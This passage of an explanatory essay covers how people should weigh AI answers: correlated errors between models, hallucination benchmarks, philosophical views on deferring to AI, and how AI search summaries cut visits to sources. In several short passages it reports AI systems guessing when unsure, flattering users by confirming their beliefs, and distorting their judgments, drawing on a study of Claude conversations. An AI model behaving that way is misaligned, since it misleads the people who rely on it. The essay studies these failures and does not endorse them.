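In the middle row, the second model copies the first answer half the time and otherwise answers for itself. It therefore agrees with a correct first answer 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and with a wrong one 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). This copying cuts the benefit of a second opinion by more than half, from 14 percentage points to 6.

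Independence matters even more when a question has many possible answers, because two models that err independently will rarely make the same mistake. With five possible answers and errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, independent agreement would justify about 98% confidence, while agreement from a copy would still justify only 80%.

The owner cannot easily tell which row applies. Two chatbots with different names may run on the same underlying model, and two different models may have learned from much of the same text or may both open the same mistaken web page. A high rate of agreement is not reassuring in itself, because copying raises it. On 100 two-answer questions, the independent models would agree about 68 times and the half-copying pair about 84 times. Someone with an answer key could measure the dependence by counting shared mistakes, about 4 for the independent pair and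 12 for the other. Testers could publish that count alongside each model's accuracy.

Goldman describes two ways a source can be partly independent of another. It can reach its view by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or it can examine the first source's reasons critically and be ready to reject them. Having one AI system check another is an attempt at critical review. For the payroll question, the owner can easily use a separate route by calling the labor office.

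### Appraisals and interests

A degree or license shows that experts have examined a person and found them competent. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a published test result, and it matters who ran the test.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. A few hours later the figure was 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI also lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so the older model's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. A reader of the announcement cannot check this explanation, though it may well be true. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent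 testing firm, reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

Goldman would tell the novice to consider who benefits. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because a novice then has no unbiased expert for comparison. AI developers have a shared interest of this kind, since they all gain if the public believes that models seldom make things up.

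Knowing the developers' interests helps little with the payroll question, since neither chatbot's developer profits from a particular wrong answer. Those interests matter much more when the question is about an AI system, or about a product that the chatbot's developer sells.

However, the difference between 2% and 51% does not necessarily come from bias. Artificial Analysis counts in an unusual way, and readers cannot interpret the number without knowing its method.

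### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A car owner who can't diagnose a fault can still see that the car runs after one mechanic's repairs and not after another's. Goldman conceded that novices often can't get such records, as when a juror hears two expert witnesses. Track records are easier to compile for AI models than for doctors or lawyers, because a tester can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a person would agree to answer.

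Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of this kind, with questions on law, health, business, software and other subjects. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, rather than how often its answers are wrong.

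Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 75 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Model B gets 55 right, gets 2 wrong and declines 43, for a rate of 2 out of 45, or about 4%. Model A gets more questions right, but 17% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with less than 4% of model B's. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have received is therefore better off with model B.

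The best real models differ about as widely as these two. In fall 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. ("Effort" sets how much computation a model does before it answers.) Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, with 79% of the questions right at maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. A low hallucination rate alone proves little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%, and a system that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

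These figures don't measure how often everyday answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for the leading models, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors. The figures also go out of date quickly. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test first appeared, in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, mainly because it was accurate. Goldman allows a novice to infer that people trained by proven experts will have similar expertise, but the novice can't safely make the same inference from one version of a model to the next. If the owner had a good year with a chatbot, that record applies only to the versions that gave the answers.

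A track record can also mislead if it counts each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. On a single try at each question, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. The paper also estimated how often a model would get every question in a family right on all four of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. For the same five models, the estimate averaged 86% of families.

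If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the models must be dependable on most families of tasks and erratic on a few. A user can therefore check an answer by asking the same question again in slightly different words. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can repeat the same mistake.

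These numbers overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in testing and at least three of four people had solved it. Individual people got 91% of the remaining originals right, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. Google researchers wrote the test and used a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade it. They had a rival company's model, Claude Fable 5.2, review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. Because the review covered only those answers, it couldn't catch wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

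The results also show why a record in one kind of task may not carry over to another. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. The owner therefore has more reason to doubt a total that a chatbot reads off a photographed timesheet than one it computes from typed hours. Lack and colleagues use the term "fallacy of composition" for the mistake of generalizing from one task, as when a hospital assumes that a system that detects pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general. The inference is often reasonable for a human expert, because someone who can prove theorems can nearly always count mugs too, but a model that can prove theorems may be unable to count them.

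### Does it take an expert to apply these tests?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five criteria distinguish better experts from worse ones, but argues that novices can't apply them in the cases where they most need help. To use agreement among experts as evidence, for example, a novice has to know whether those experts are independent enough, but good scientists constantly depend on one another. A biologist may accept evolutionary theory largely on trust without being anything like a guru's follower. How much dependence is healthy varies by subfield, so only a specialist can judge it.

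The other criteria have similar problems. A novice who relies on other experts' appraisals must still decide which appraisers to believe. Checking results helps only partly, since a driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who passes judgment in another and often gets it wrong. He argues that if trespassing experts are unreliable, people with no expertise can hardly do better. In his view, people actually use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, which works only if they believed the right sources to begin with.

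AI systems support Levy's argument in a way his paper misses. He uses ChatGPT as an example of a success that anyone can observe, saying he can easily tell when it has broken down because it then produces "obvious nonsense or nothing at all". That is true of a crash but not of the errors that matter, such as the 270 mg overdose, which looked like any other answer. Test results also need interpretation. An owner who saw 2% in one place and 51% in another might conclude that somebody was lying.

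But Levy has in mind long-running public disputes, such as those over climate change, in which well-funded people imitate the marks of expertise. He says that disputes don't usually last when track records are easy to read. Many questions people ask chatbots are not disputed. No one is trying to obscure how long a bakery must keep its payroll records, and the owner can find out without deciding which of the two chatbots is more reliable. Levy's objection has more force when there is nothing that a non-expert can check, as when a patient asks which of two treatments suits a rare condition. The patient then has to rely on a doctor or a tester, and on existing reasons to trust them.

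### Does it help to show people the evidence?

Goldman's criteria are mostly ways to judge a source. Some AI systems also let users see the grounds for a particular answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with those grounds. They recruited 208 people online and gave each eight claims, such as that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

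One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the remaining group saw only the verdict and the percentage restated. Warren and colleagues arranged for half of the verdicts to be wrong.

Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could clearly tell them apart to some degree, but about a third of the verdicts they used were wrong. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, but the certainty percentage did. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although Warren and colleagues had balanced the materials so that both kinds were wrong equally often. Participants had no way to know that the percentage was uninformative.

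Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies where the evidence was behind links to other websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Warren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to convenience, since their documents opened right next to the verdict. The task probably also helped, because it told people to decide whether to rely on the AI system. Some people seem to have relied on the explanations instead of reading the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them.

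In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who could read the evidence behind an AI system's verdicts, and mostly did, still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence enabled people to evaluate the system's output successfully, but the experiment can't establish that because all three groups had the evidence. The documents didn't name their authors or publishers. Participants were told to treat them as reasonably reliable, but many complained that they couldn't fully trust evidence without knowing where it came from. Some tried to guess the source from the format and language, and gave more credit to documents that contained statistics.

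## Should people defer to an AI that is more reliable than they are?

Half of the verdicts in Warren and colleagues' experiment were wrong, so participants had good reason to doubt them. Deciding whether to defer is harder when someone knows that a system is usually more accurate than they are. The bakery owner has a rough idea of the overtime rules and correctly classifies 70% of shifts as overtime or regular time. An AI system correctly classifies 90%. The owner thinks one baker's Sunday shift is regular time, but the system classifies it as overtime. Should the owner drop their own view, or treat the system's answer as one consideration among several?

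Philosophers use the term "preemption" for dropping one's own view in this way. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. Jennifer Lackey describes and rejects their position in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). A preemptive reason, in Zagzebski's words, is "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". On this view, the owner can remember why the Sunday shift seemed ordinary, but shouldn't weigh those reasons against the system's answer. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

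### The track-record argument

Raz imagines someone who makes up their own mind first and then, when the authority disagrees, gives its answer some extra weight. When this changes their mind, they make mistakes only as often as the authority does. Otherwise they stick with their own judgment, which is less reliable than the authority's. Raz concludes that they can match the authority's record only by letting its verdict replace their own every time.

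If the bakery owner's errors are independent of the system's, then out of 100 shifts both will be right about 63, only the system about 27, only the owner about 7, and neither about 3. They disagree about 34 shifts, and the system is right about 27 of those, or 79%. The owner, who is right 70% of the time overall, is right in only 21% of disagreements. If the owner overrode the system in half of the disagreements, and was no better than chance at choosing which half, they would get 80 shifts right instead of 90.

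Zagzebski adds a comparison between people and rats. The task is to predict the next flash of light. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

The faults that make people unreliable may also affect how they weigh evidence. Lackey gives the example of someone who is bad at recognizing sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If this person weighs the colleague's word against their own impressions, sexism may distort the weighing too. Similarly, an owner who would rather not pay overtime should be suspicious of any second thoughts that would save money.

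### The expert as an adviser

Lackey nevertheless rejects preemption, partly because it seems to leave people unable to notice an absurd answer. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and replies that the patient can stop treating the physician as an authority because the patient trusts the physician less than their own belief that this is too many pills. Lackey points out that the instruction seems absurd only in light of other things the patient knows, so the patient is still weighing evidence.

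She also objects that members of a cult may sincerely judge its teachings to be a better guide than their own thinking, because the cult shaped the beliefs they judge with. She argues that preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, and that someone who loses faith in an authority after years of deferring to it may have gathered no other evidence in the meantime.

On the track-record argument, Lackey notes that a person could follow an authority every time without setting their own reasons aside, by giving the authority's view enough weight to always outweigh them. She also says that a person would do better to follow the authority except when certain that it is wrong than to follow it every time.

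Whether a person should overrule a more reliable system when they feel certain depends on how often they are right in those cases. Say the owner feels certain about 20 shifts in every 100 and follows the system on the other 80, and the system is right 90% of the time in both groups. If the owner is right about 98% of the shifts they feel certain about, they will get 91.6 right per 100, compared with 90 if they always defer. If they are right about only 80% of them, they will get 88. Raz's argument assumes that no other relevant information is available. An owner who can tell which of their judgments are good has such information, but feeling sure is not enough.

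Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, always weighing their testimony alongside other evidence. Her model is a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides and reach their own verdict. An adviser should also be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying on the word of a competent colleague. Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know the diagnosis, but thinks she shouldn't flatly assert it, because she couldn't explain or defend it to the patient.

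A chatbot can answer as many follow-up questions as a person has, which may make it useful as an adviser. Lackey also suggests that laypeople who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains things more clearly or listens better. This is poor guidance for choosing a chatbot, since nearly all of them are fluent. A clear explanation may help the owner understand the overtime rules, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot is right about whether the Sunday shift counts.

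### Lange's case against preemption by AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems should count as epistemic authorities because they are much better placed than their users to reach the truth in a particular domain. But Lange thinks preemption, where users replace their own reasoning with the authority's judgment, is more dangerous with AI than with human experts. Users who see an impressive record may assume that the system has already considered everything they know. AI systems also give fewer signs that they are out of their depth, whereas a human expert may hesitate or depart from the field's standard methods. And if the AI doesn't explain its diagnosis, a doctor who sets aside their own reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it.

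The point about warning signs applies to the many AI systems that guess when they don't know the answer, but it doesn't hold for AI in general, since some chatbots decline most of the questions they can't answer.

Lange defends a *total evidence view*, on which the system's output adds to the user's reasons instead of replacing them. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

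1. The question falls outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these applies, Lange's user and Zagzebski's reach the same answer. But Lange's user still considers their own reasons and watches for exceptions. Lange hopes this will also keep experts from losing their skills.

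Lange argues that this gives people an epistemic reason to keep humans in control of AI, in addition to the usual arguments from accountability or autonomy. On Lange's view, oversight helps people reach the truth, because somebody has to notice when one of the four conditions holds and decide what to do about it.

This is a good reason for oversight only if the overseer notices the right cases. The owner who overrode the system in half of all disagreements was also overseeing it, but made the results worse. Not all four conditions require a human, since a program could check whether a question falls outside the tested domain. The case for a human is strongest for the fourth condition, because people on the spot often know things that nobody has entered into the system.

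### Can a non-expert tell when to stop deferring?

The 90% figure is an average, and the system may do much worse on some kinds of shift. If the owner is still right 70% of the time and errors are still independent, the balance changes as follows:

| AI's accuracy on this kind of shift | How often the two disagree | How often the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 79% |
| 80% | 38% | 63% |
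| 70% | 42% | 50% |
| 60% | 46% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |

The owner should defer to the system wherever it is more accurate than they are, and otherwise use their own judgment. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes this target as "appropriate reliance", meaning that people follow the AI when it is right and they are wrong, and ignore it when it is wrong and they are right. Reaching this target depends on identifying the kinds of cases where the system does badly.

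Frequent disagreement may mean that either the system or the owner is unreliable. If they disagree about half of all public-holiday shifts, the system may be no better than chance on those shifts. But they would disagree equally often if the system were still right 90% of the time and the owner were guessing. Rulings from an outside source, such as the labor office, can distinguish the two cases. Out of ten disputed holiday shifts, the office would side with the system about three times if the system's answers were no better than chance, and about nine times if the owner were guessing.

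Lange's conditions give the owner other clues, some much easier to use than others. If the developer had said that it tested the system only on national rules, and the bakery came under a regional agreement, the owner could recognize a mismatch of domain. But a general-purpose chatbot rarely comes with such a statement, and a system's weak spots may not follow the boundaries between subjects.

People can notice recurring errors only if they learn the right answers. Bakers will complain if the system underpays them for night shifts but may keep quiet if it overpays them, so the owner could notice the underpayments and miss the overpayments. When an accountant disagrees with the system, the owner will see the conflict at once but will need something like Goldman's criteria to decide whether the accountant is comparably reliable.

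New evidence is the easiest of the four for a non-expert to recognize. The owner may know that two bakers swapped shifts and that the timesheet doesn't show it. They may not know whether the swap matters legally, but they know the system didn't have this information. Lange suggests giving the system the missing fact and asking again, which would help as long as the system doesn't change its answer merely to agree with the user.

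False alarms can easily cancel the benefit of spotting real problems. Suppose the system is right only 50% of the time on a tenth of all shifts and about 94% of the time on the rest, which still averages 90%. If the owner used their own judgment only on that tenth, overall accuracy would rise to 92%. But each time they overruled the system on one of the other shifts, they would replace a 94% chance of being right with a 70% chance. Doing so on one in eleven of those shifts would erase the whole gain, even if the owner also caught every shift in the unreliable tenth.

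An owner who suspects a problem should usually ask someone better informed before overruling the system. If the suspicion is wrong, the owner has made an unnecessary phone call instead of issuing a wrong pay slip. Asking also helps with a gap in Lange's account. Lange says that few current systems qualify as authorities, because their developers would have to show sustained accuracy, keep checking it, and give users the means to detect trouble. Some medical imaging systems come close. But an owner who won't defer to a system that falls short still has to decide what to pay the baker, and their own guess may be worse than the system's.

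Explanations don't reliably help people notice when an AI is wrong. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on AI without making their joint decisions more accurate, particularly when the AI was wrong. Making people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, but they find it less convenient or satisfying. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning.

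### How people defer in practice

People don't seem to settle on one policy. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, analyzed interviews with 31 academics about how they use AI in research and teaching. The interviews came from two separately collected sets and covered several disciplines and regions. Yang and Ma coded how the academics assessed AI, what kind of trust they placed in it and how they saw their own standing as knowers, along with their activities and the metaphors they used. Five types of relationship emerged:

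- epistemic abstention
- instrumental reliance
- contingent delegation
- co-agency collaboration
- authority displacement

Contingent delegation seems closest to Lange's policy, and authority displacement seems closest to preemption. Yang and Ma stress that these relationships depend on the practice, so the same academic can fit more than one of the five types. Someone might let AI tidy their references but refuse to let it judge a student's argument. The study is too small to show how common each type is, and what interviewees say about their habits may not match what they do.

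*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) draws a related distinction between delegating an inquiry and offloading a belief. Someone who tells an AI system "research this; I'll decide" delegates the inquiry but keeps the final say, whereas someone who just adopts its recommendation offloads the belief.

Records of real conversations give a better idea of how often people defer entirely to an AI's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential", and say that deference is not disempowering in itself. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations,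 and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

Only about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the rate was 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, and mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

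Explicit submission to the AI was also rare. In about 1 in 3,900 conversations, users treated Claude as an absolute authority, with some calling it "Master" and asking permission for routine decisions. A far more common problem was that users asked for a verdict, such as whether a partner was manipulative, or a script, such as a message to an ex, and accepted it with little pushback.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets a message may never return to say so.

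These estimates cover one company's users and depend on an AI model's ratings. More than 95% of those ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs in the conversations, it usually did so by confirming what they already suspected, and seldom by inventing something new. The overtime example leaves out this problem. When the bakery owner and an independent system agree about a shift, they are right 95% of the time (63 out of 66 shifts). If the system agreed with whatever the owner suggested, they would be right only 70% of the time. People who think they are deferring to an authority may therefore be hearing their own opinion repeated, with no disagreement to give them a reason to check it.

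User ratings might not reveal this. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above it when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

### When an AI corrects the expert

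People also depend on AI indirectly, through doctors and other professionals who use it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people to play a student planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. In half of the six versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course choice, then found the mistake by consulting a rule book, asking an AI system to check, or receiving an automatic warning from one. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could verify it.

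Participants who saw the adviser make a mistake trusted them less and were less willing to use them again, even though the mistake was corrected. But they didn't trust the AI significantly more for having caught it. It also made no significant difference whether the adviser asked for the AI's help or the AI stepped in automatically.

It is reasonable to trust an adviser less after they make a mistake, and it may also be reasonable not to trust the AI more after it corrects them. The AI was always right, but participants couldn't confirm that, and a single correction is little evidence of reliability. However, if advisers lose clients whenever an AI visibly corrects them, they have a reason to hide the corrections, which would deprive clients of useful evidence about their advisers.

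In a second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and imagine being the patient. The technician made either no mistakes or two, but always completed a satisfactory scan. When Kim and colleagues combined the results with those of the 157 people in the course-planning study, they found that mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human expert but did not significantly change trust in the AI.

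This time, the ratings depended on how AI was involved in the work. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 when an AI system monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.61 when the technician used a reference book instead. The course adviser's ratings had ranged only from 5.67 to 5.87. The technician performed equally well under all three arrangements, so a patient who used these impressions to decide whom to trust would favor a technician with an automatic monitor even though that technician was no better at scanning.

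## Does getting answers from AI narrow access to knowledge?

The bakery owner could defer sensibly on every question and still stop noticing where the answers come from. If millions of people do the same, the sources may get worse, because people write encyclopedia articles, forum posts and news reports partly for the readers who visit. But AI also gives answers to people who previously had no one to ask.

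### What people gain

An owner who can't afford an employment lawyer and can't follow the regulation can ask a chatbot to explain it in plain language, then ask about whatever is still unclear. Marchal and colleagues expect AI agents to broaden access to specialized knowledge by adapting explanations to each learner. They argue for this benefit but don't measure it.

Workplaces provide better evidence. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that customer-support agents resolved problems faster with help from a language model. Less experienced agents gained the most, which suggests that the system was giving them knowledge their experienced colleagues already had. However, the study measured how well people did their jobs. This is evidence that they got useful answers, but it doesn't show whether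 they could find or explain the reasons behind those answers.

### Fewer people open the sources

Google says more than 2 billion people see its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked a link inside the summary in only about 1% of searches with a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also reports 1% and finds that people were more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary, but it seems to use the same panel, so it adds little independent support.

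These figures can't establish that the summaries caused the drop, because Google is more likely to show summaries for questions than for other searches. In spring 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) got a summary for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. Someone who types a question may want a single fact, and might have left without clicking even if there had been no summary.

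Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem with a field experiment in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026, and for two weeks it either left the summaries in place or removed them. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no click at all by 34.5%. Pew's figures imply a drop in clicks of about 47%, so the summaries probably caused most of the difference that Pew observed.

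People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches. They may have saved time without noticing, but this experiment offers little evidence that a large gain in convenience made up for the lost clicks.

Most people weren't opening many sources before AI summaries, either. Even without a summary, Pew's panel clicked on an ordinary result in only 15% of searches. But a list of results can inform people before they click on anything. An owner who sees "three years" in one headline and "six years" in another learns that the sources disagree, whereas a summary that gives only one of the numbers hides this.

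A single answer can also leave out whole categories. For *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) repeatedly asked two small language models to list twenty languages. Italian came up 508 times and sign languages came up once, although by Peterson's figures about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian. Today's models are much better than those two, and a user can ask for sign languages by name, but asking only helps users who already know what is missing.

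### Do the sources support the answer?

A link gives someone access to the grounds for a claim only if the linked page supports the claim. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google. They broke the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages its summary cited.

The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the other 7.0% didn't appear in the text the researchers' software could retrieve. Parts of the pages that the software couldn't read may have supported some of that 7.0%. If the 11.0% figure is accurate, a summary that makes ten claims will contain about one unsupported claim on average.

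An unsupported claim can still be true. If a summary correctly says "three years" but links to a page about tax records, the owner has the right answer but can't confirm it from the link. A study that scored only accuracy would miss this failure.

Google's summaries may do better than other systems. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, in which between 50% and 90% of statements were not fully supported by the sources they cited. The gap is large, but "fully supported" may be a stricter test than the one applied to Google's summaries, and the two evaluations used different questions.

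Xu and colleagues also found that the sites cited in summaries were more credible on average than the sites on the first page of results. An earlier study by Sinan Aral and colleagues found the opposite, but it sorted sites into broad classes, while Xu and colleagues gave each site a numerical score. But a site's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim it was cited for, so the owner can't assume a claim is well grounded just because it links to a reputable site.

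### What happens to the sources

Fewer clicks mean fewer readers for the sites that supply the answers. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Xu and colleagues estimated that AI summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia by about 15%, although the summaries cite Wikipedia so often that they could have increased it. The effect on searches that displayed a summary was probably larger, since the data also covered other search engines and many searches for which Google showed no summary. Another study found that AI summaries increased engagement on Reddit, so the losses aren't universal.

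Losing contributors could do more damage than losing readers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite evidence that people read and write less on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measured the fall relative to comparable platforms and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT, so it doesn't just reflect an older decline. Kallel and El Louadi report that activity has kept falling since then, but they give no such comparison for the later losses.

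Some of those questions may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi stress that data from one platform can't show whether knowledge has disappeared or moved. But programmers outside a company can't read an explanation on its internal wiki.

News publishers' figures are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews can't explain the whole drop in traffic, because Google introduced them in 2024. A survey by the trade group Digital Content Next covered eight weeks in mid-2025, when AI Overviews were in wide use. The median publisher's traffic from Google search was 10% lower than a year earlier, and twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the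 decline AI caused.

Websites often lose income when they lose visits. At least half of the pages that Xu and colleagues found in AI summaries carried display advertising, which pays only when somebody visits. Agarwal (2026) reports that the summaries did not affect clicks on Google's own sponsored results. Google therefore keeps its income from those clicks while the sites used in the summaries lose advertising income.

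How much this affects knowledge depends on what people stop writing. A government will publish its payroll regulation even if nobody clicks on it. But a bookkeeper who used to explain the exemptions on a forum may stop if no one asks, and a local newspaper may no longer have the money to report changes to the rules.

### How rare knowledge could disappear

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that the more reliable AI answers become, the less reason people have to understand why they are true. Language models mostly pass on information that people have already justified. If people stop justifying claims, the models will have less to pass on. Hila's argument is philosophical, but two formal models describe how such a decline might happen.

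Peterson's model is the simpler one. It represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Each of 25 people repeatedly decides whether to learn from the whole curve, from a cheaper AI source that leaves out the tails, or not at all. In the main version, the AI source omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the center, or about two-fifths of the whole. The community's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent things its members learned.

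Every ten rounds a new generation takes over and assumes that this picture covers everything there is to know. The AI source then cuts the edges off a curve that is already narrower. After nine generations, on a scale from 0 to 1, the community's picture is 0.09 from the truth if the two sources cost the same, 0.22 if the AI source is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if it is half price.

The assumptions are harsh, and Peterson shows that the results depend heavily on them. If the AI source leaves out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the center (about 5%), the effect is minimal. Without the generational change, the tails get thinner but the loss doesn't grow over time. People also do better when they quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, because they are rewarded for supplying what the community lacks. People in a real community might not notice, since it is hard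 to judge the value of a fact they have never heard of.

### How the habit of learning could disappear

Acemoglu and colleagues study a different danger, in which AI gives people excellent advice and they stop doing the work that keeps shared knowledge up to date. Their model has the following steps:

1. A good decision takes general knowledge, such as how overtime law works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as who worked which shift.
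2. The effort of learning produces both. An owner who works out the holiday rules for their own staff can also explain them to other bakers.
3. The owner bears the whole cost of this effort but gets almost none of the benefit to others, and so considers only their own case when deciding how much to learn.
4. An AI agent that handles the particular case well makes the effort less worthwhile. People learn less, and less reaches the common stock.
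5. The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it. As it shrinks, learning about one's own case pays off less as well, and people cut back further.

In the model, X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by the precision of the community's best estimate (one divided by its variance). E is what people's learning adds to X in one period, and Σ² is how much the world changes before the next period. The stock is then 1 / (1/(X + E) + Σ²).

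Suppose that Σ² is 0.1, and that the stock of knowledge, X, and people's contribution, E, are both 5. The next value of X is 1 / (0.1 + 0.1), which is 5 again, so knowledge holds steady. If AI permanently halves people's contribution to 2.5, X gradually falls to about 3.9 and stays there, a loss of roughly a fifth. Knowledge collapses only if people keep reducing their effort as the stock shrinks.

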